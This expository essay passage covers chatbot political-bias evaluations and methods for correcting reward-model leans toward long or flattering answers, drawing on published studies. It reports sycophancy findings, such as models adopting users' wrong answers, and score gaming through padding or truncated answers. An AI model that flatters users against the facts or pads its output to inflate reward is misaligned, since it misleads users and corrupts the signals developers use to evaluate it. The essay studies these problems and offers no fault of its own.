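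Under this definition, disagreeing with a user about facts doesn't count as dismissing the user's view, and covering only one side is a fault only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". Someone still has to decide which questions those are. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, objected that OpenAI's idea of bias was too narrow and that neutral questions had also produced biased answers. But one of MRC's questions asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for a government shutdown, so a chatbot that followed the instruction had to take a side.

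Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines the goal as even-handedness. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. An AI grader checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5, which had improved on OpenAI's test, came fifth of six on Anthropic's. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, but this test doesn't score accuracy.

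Anthropic has since reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer Claude models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), from a site run by AI, describes a small check of two of these models with different questions. A grader from outside Anthropic judged the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs of mirrored prompts.

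The US definition comes from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July of that year. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must be truthful and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. "Ideological neutrality" means that they must be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

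These principles may be compatible even if truthful models lean left, because the neutrality principle forbids developers to encode partisan judgements *intentionally*, unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. Fulay and colleagues didn't intend their models to favour labour unions. A developer who trained a model on facts and got the same result wouldn't obviously have broken the rule, although an agency that cared only about the model's answers might disagree.

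The government has since turned the order into contract terms. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political questions. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

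By October 2026, agencies were using different language. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a new contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time. Three weeks later, however, the Pentagon issued guidance that keeps both principles and calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

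### When equal treatment and accuracy conflict

Suppose one user asks a chat assistant for the best case for compulsory family leave, and another asks for the best case against it. The assistant can write a good, accurate essay for each. It can treat the users equally and still be accurate because they disagree mainly about values and there is a reasonable case on each side.

Suppose one user asks what research supports the view that people caused most of the recent global warming, and another asks the same about natural processes. The answer to a SciQ question on this subject is "human actions", and the evidence for human causes is far stronger. If a grader expected evidence of similar strength in both responses, the assistant could score well only by exaggerating the case for natural causes or understating the case for human ones.

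The assistant could still treat the two users equally in another sense, by answering both politely and telling both what the evidence supports. But applying the same rule to everyone can produce unequal results. If users make 100 false claims, 60 of them popular on the right and 40 on the left, an assistant that corrects every false claim will correct the right more often. To correct each side 40 times, it would have to leave 20 false claims uncorrected. If the proportions were reversed, the same rule would make it look biased against the left.

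The case for putting accuracy first is that people use these systems to find things out, and an answer that gives a false claim half the space will mislead them. Hagendorff argues that giving equal weight to fringe claims would make a model seem more neutral but less honest. The Brennan Center (2025) expected the US order to make AI less reliable, partly because the order lets agencies define what counts as truth-seeking and neutral.

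The case for even-handedness is strongest where there is no agreed answer. Anthropic argues that a model which quietly argues better for one side fails to respect users' independence. Fulay and colleagues add that groups who already have little trust in science may trust it even less if they think the models are hostile to their values. Developers also risk describing their own values as accuracy. Hagendorff starts with climate science but makes the much broader claim that a harmless and honest model must lean left. Yet he acknowledges that conservatives may give more weight to loyalty, authority and tradition, and that developers have mostly left these values out. Choosing harm and fairness over loyalty is not a factual discovery, so findings in climate science don't justify a lean that results from that choice.

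On purely factual questions, accuracy should come first, because nobody benefits from being told something false for the sake of balance. Even-handedness is a better guide for the values in dispute over family leave. Many political questions, including the clean-energy pair, mix facts and values. An assistant that answers them has to separate what an economist could check from what depends on the user's values, and a developer who leans politically can get that separation wrong without noticing.

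## When should a reward model's lean be corrected?

Developers should correct a lean to the extent that they have reason to think it is an error, and then check how the correction changed the assistant they trained. They have studied the lean towards long answers more than any other. Reward models have often scored long answers higher than short ones, and some attempts to correct this have cut padding without visibly reducing quality. Other attempts have produced reward models that score a wrong answer higher than a long correct one.

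### Why longer answers win

Length can influence a preference label directly, go along with quality, or help to produce quality:

| Role of length | Causal path | What the labels get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | length → label | They overrate long answers |
| By-product of quality | care → quality → label, and care → length | Nothing |
| Part of quality | length → room for useful content → quality → label | Nothing |

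A hurried labeller may take length as a sign of thoroughness, which makes length a spurious cue. A careful writer may produce answers that are better and also longer, even though the extra words don't make them better. An answer that covers both the price of eggs and the lives of caged hens needs more words than one that covers only the price.

Even when the labels are accurate, a reward model can reward a feature that is only correlated with quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a hidden factor, the user's engagement, raised both the quality and the length of answers. Length had no effect on preferences, but an ordinary regression still gave it a weight of about 0.53, so an assistant trained on the resulting scores could have raised them by padding its answers.

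All three paths may be present in the farm-animal pairs, where the higher-weight answer will often be the longer one. Suppose the company rewrites both answers to the same length and the labellers' count falls from 700 to 640. This would mean that at least 60 of their choices depended on length. But if the rewriting cut a useful description of the cages, some of those 60 choices may have been right.

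### How much of the gain came from length?

In early experiments, much of the apparent benefit of reward training came from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on a set of technical questions.

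They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for normal reward training. Training with the formula must have changed more than the answers' length, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than the formula did, but these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judges may also have favoured length.

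One of their corrections was to discard training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the technical questions, this cut the reward model's accuracy at predicting the labels from 70% to 62%. Yet AI judges preferred the assistant trained with this model to the normally trained one 57% of the time, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. If labels favour length, a reward model that stops favouring it should predict them less well, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost useful signal. It may have done so on the conversations, where accuracy fell from 80% to 73% and the resulting assistant won only 44% of the time.

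Newer methods of reward training can improve answers without lengthening them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the average length of answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. A method that rescales the reward according to length raised the model's score on the test from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

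### Correcting length with a regression

In the AlpacaEval test, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is how often the model wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated how often the model would win if both models' answers were equally long.

They first fitted a regression to the judge's choices, in the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

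$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{model} + \text{length} + \text{instruction})}}$$

The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, with a limit on how much very large differences can count. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculated the model's average chance of winning. For example, if the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero, the chance of winning falls from 69% to 55% when the length term is removed.

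The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. Telling one version of GPT-4 to be brief or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and the one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from unnamed models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the correction removed more error than useful signal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rise in correlation fell just short of conventional statistical significance and the people voting may also be swayed by length.

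The regression doesn't separate padding from useful content, so setting the length term to zero removes the effect of both. It can also attribute a loss to an answer's shortness when the answer lost because it was bad. A developer could exploit this by deliberately cutting off a model's answers to the instructions it handles badly. Dubois and colleagues constrained the length term to prevent this.

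### Correcting length with rewritten answers

A causal test needs to change only the length of an answer, which is difficult because a language model that lengthens an answer may also alter its tone or grammar. *RATE* (2024) therefore uses a language model to lengthen the answer and then shorten the longer version, and the researcher compares the two rewritten versions. Both have been through the rewriter, so its incidental changes should roughly cancel.

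Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this procedure to measure several leans in reward models, and then used rewritten answers to correct them. To correct length, they took these steps:

1. They checked the winning and losing answers in an existing set of preference labels for excessive length.
2. Where neither answer was too long, they had GPT-4o pad the losing one.
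3. They added a new training pair in which the original winner beat the padded loser.
4. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further.

Disagreement with the majority of human judges fell by 3.4 percentage points for length, 22.8 points for vague answers and 17.1 points for needless jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so there was no sign of a large loss of useful signal. But people had judged only 100 pairs for each feature, so the small change for length is weak evidence.

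The new pairs are meant to teach a reward model that padding adds nothing, but because the padded answer always loses, the model could learn that length is bad. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties, such as two answers matched with a question that neither addresses. Training on these ties penalises a reward model for still preferring, for example, the answer with bullet points. If the company thinks padding is harmless, it could similarly add ties to the farm-animal pairs, each between an answer and a padded version with the same content.

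### Is flattery easier to judge?

A preference for answers that agree with the user is easier to classify as a distortion than a preference for longer answers, because extra words can contain something useful. A user's belief that hens have teeth doesn't make it any more likely that they do. A judge whose verdict on the facts follows the user's opinion therefore fails the test of whether the verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes.

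In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found evidence that, other things being equal, human labellers preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. Their regression predicted which answer people had preferred from 23 features of each pair. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

But agreeing with someone who is right is simply correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to sort users' claims by whether they were valid, in three collections of human preferences. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The overall gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they varied with the kind of claim:

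| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morality or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid claims. The classification is also least reliable for those claims, because the grader had to decide which moral views were invalid.

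Flattery is easier to recognise than a bad preference for length, but it may be harder to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions the models could answer correctly when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the part of each model's internal representation that corresponded to agreement, but they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss.

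Chat assistants show the same trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also often ignored good advice. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, yet Opus 5 adopted suggestions from a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

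Training a model against flattery can make it reject valid corrections. According to *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned to resist flattery accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that developers should aim for models that resist pressure but still respond to evidence.

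*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a more selective correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. To apply it, a developer has to know which beliefs are false. The developer could check whether a user is wrong about how much room a caged hen has. But if the user says that she cares more about cheap eggs than about hens, the developer has no similar way to check whether she is wrong, and an answer that respects her priorities isn't necessarily flattery.

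### How much of a lean should developers remove?

Developers can correct a lean partly when they aren't sure that it is an error. The following rule is an illustration, not an established method. The labellers chose the higher-weight answer in 70% of pairs, a lean of 20 percentage points relative to an even split. Suppose this lean is wholly error with probability $p$ and wholly accurate otherwise. If the company removes $c$ points, it leaves an error of $20 - c$ in the first case and creates an error of $c$ in the second. The expected squared error is

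$$p(20 - c)^2 + (1 - p)c^2$$

which is lowest when $c = 20p$. The best correction therefore removes the fraction $p$ of the lean. If $p$ is 0.3, the company should remove 6 points and aim for 64%:

| Correction | Expected squared error when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 120 |
| Remove 6 points | 84 |
| Remove all 20 points | 280 |

The resulting 64% is sure to be wrong, since the right figure is either 50% or 70%, but it avoids the 20-point error of choosing the wrong one. Pulling a noisy reading towards an average is a similar compromise.

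Removing 6 points is better than removing nothing whenever $p$ is above 0.15, so the company doesn't need to know $p$ exactly. But it does need some evidence about $p$, such as whether the lean shrinks when labellers learn more. If the lean is a preference for padding that adds nothing, $p$ may be close to 1.

The rule covers only two possibilities, but the lean could also be partly wrong or too small. To minimise expected squared error, the company should remove the average error across all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the right figure has a 30% chance of being 50%, a 50% chance of being 70% and a 20% chance of being 85%. The lean is too large by 20 points in the first case and too small by 15 in the last, so the average error is $0.3 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 15 = 3$ points.

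The best correction also changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If removing an accurate lean does three times as much harm as leaving an equally large error in place, the company should remove 2.5 points instead of 6. If leaving the error does three times as much harm, it should remove 11.25. If the two mistakes are equally harmful but harm rises in proportion to the error instead of its square, the company should remove none of the lean when $p$ is below one half and all of it when $p$ is above one half.

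Finally, the company has to choose whether to measure the lean in the reward model or in the assistant trained with it. Suppose it corrects the reward model's preference from 70% to 64%, then trains an assistant using the idealised formula from Christian and colleagues with β = 5. The assistant will give the higher-weight answer about 95% of the time, compared with 99% without the correction. If the company cares about what users see, it should apply the rule to the assistant's answers.

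### When a correction goes too far

A developer who tries to remove 6 points may remove more, or may change something else. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model became more likely to prefer these answers to wrong ones. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, became less likely to do so. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models scored longer maths answers lower.

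Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected for flattery. Their reward models already preferred flattering answers less often than people did, and the correction raised the models' disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%. This made the models worse at the task the researchers had set, which was to match human preferences. The scores may not have become less accurate, however, because the people may have liked flattery too much.

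Sometimes a weaker correction works better. Fein and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' preference for confident answers, and measured the correlation between the confidence each model favoured and whether the answer was correct. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with a half-strength correction but fell to 0.10 at full strength. For another, full strength was best. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) picks the correction that changes a reward model's scores most without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on held-out preference labels. When Liu and colleagues used it to train one assistant, answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and an AI judge rated them slightly better and less sycophantic. But if all the labellers share a distortion, removing it will look like a loss of accuracy, so the method may correct too little.

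A correction can also replace one distortion with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small Llama model. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model expressed more confidence. Accuracy stayed at its original level in runs without the penalty. The penalty probably discouraged expressions of doubt because they take up words. It had no clear effect on sycophancy in this experiment. A length penalty might still encourage flattery, because when eight models responded to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault, the responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter.

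Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or shifts the problem elsewhere. Training changes the answers an assistant writes, and the new ones may not resemble those in the fixed set. The researchers recommend training an assistant with the corrected reward model, or at least using the model to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers as well as their accuracy. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had succeeded.

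A developer can weaken a correction that is too strong. But if length was partly a sign of useful content, weakening the correction may not be enough, because any correction that treats all length alike will remove some of that content. The developer would first have to separate padding from useful content.

### Reporting a lean openly

For the farm-animal pairs, the company may have no good way to estimate $p$. It could remove half the lean, which would give a squared error of 100 whether the lean was wholly error or wholly accurate. But the direction of that correction depends on the baseline. Removing half the lean moves the figure from 70% to 60% if the baseline is an even split, but to 80% if the baseline is the 90% rate at which the animal-welfare scientists chose the higher-weight answer. If the company can't say which baseline is more likely to be right, it has no reason to prefer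 either correction.

The company can instead leave the lean in place and report it. A useful report would give the size of the lean, the baseline, how the company chose the pairs and who labelled them. It would also show how the assistant's answers change under a few different corrections. Dubois and colleagues list original and corrected win rates side by side, so readers who think length matters can use the original figures. The company could also publish its labels, so that a developer with better evidence could apply a different correction.

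The company has to train its assistant on some set of scores, and using the uncorrected ones has the same effect as assuming that $p$ is zero, so leaving the lean in place isn't neutral. Most users will also never read the report. Still, an unreported correction would be worse. It would build the company's own view of how much hens matter into the assistant, and anyone who later studied the scores could mistake that view for the labellers'.
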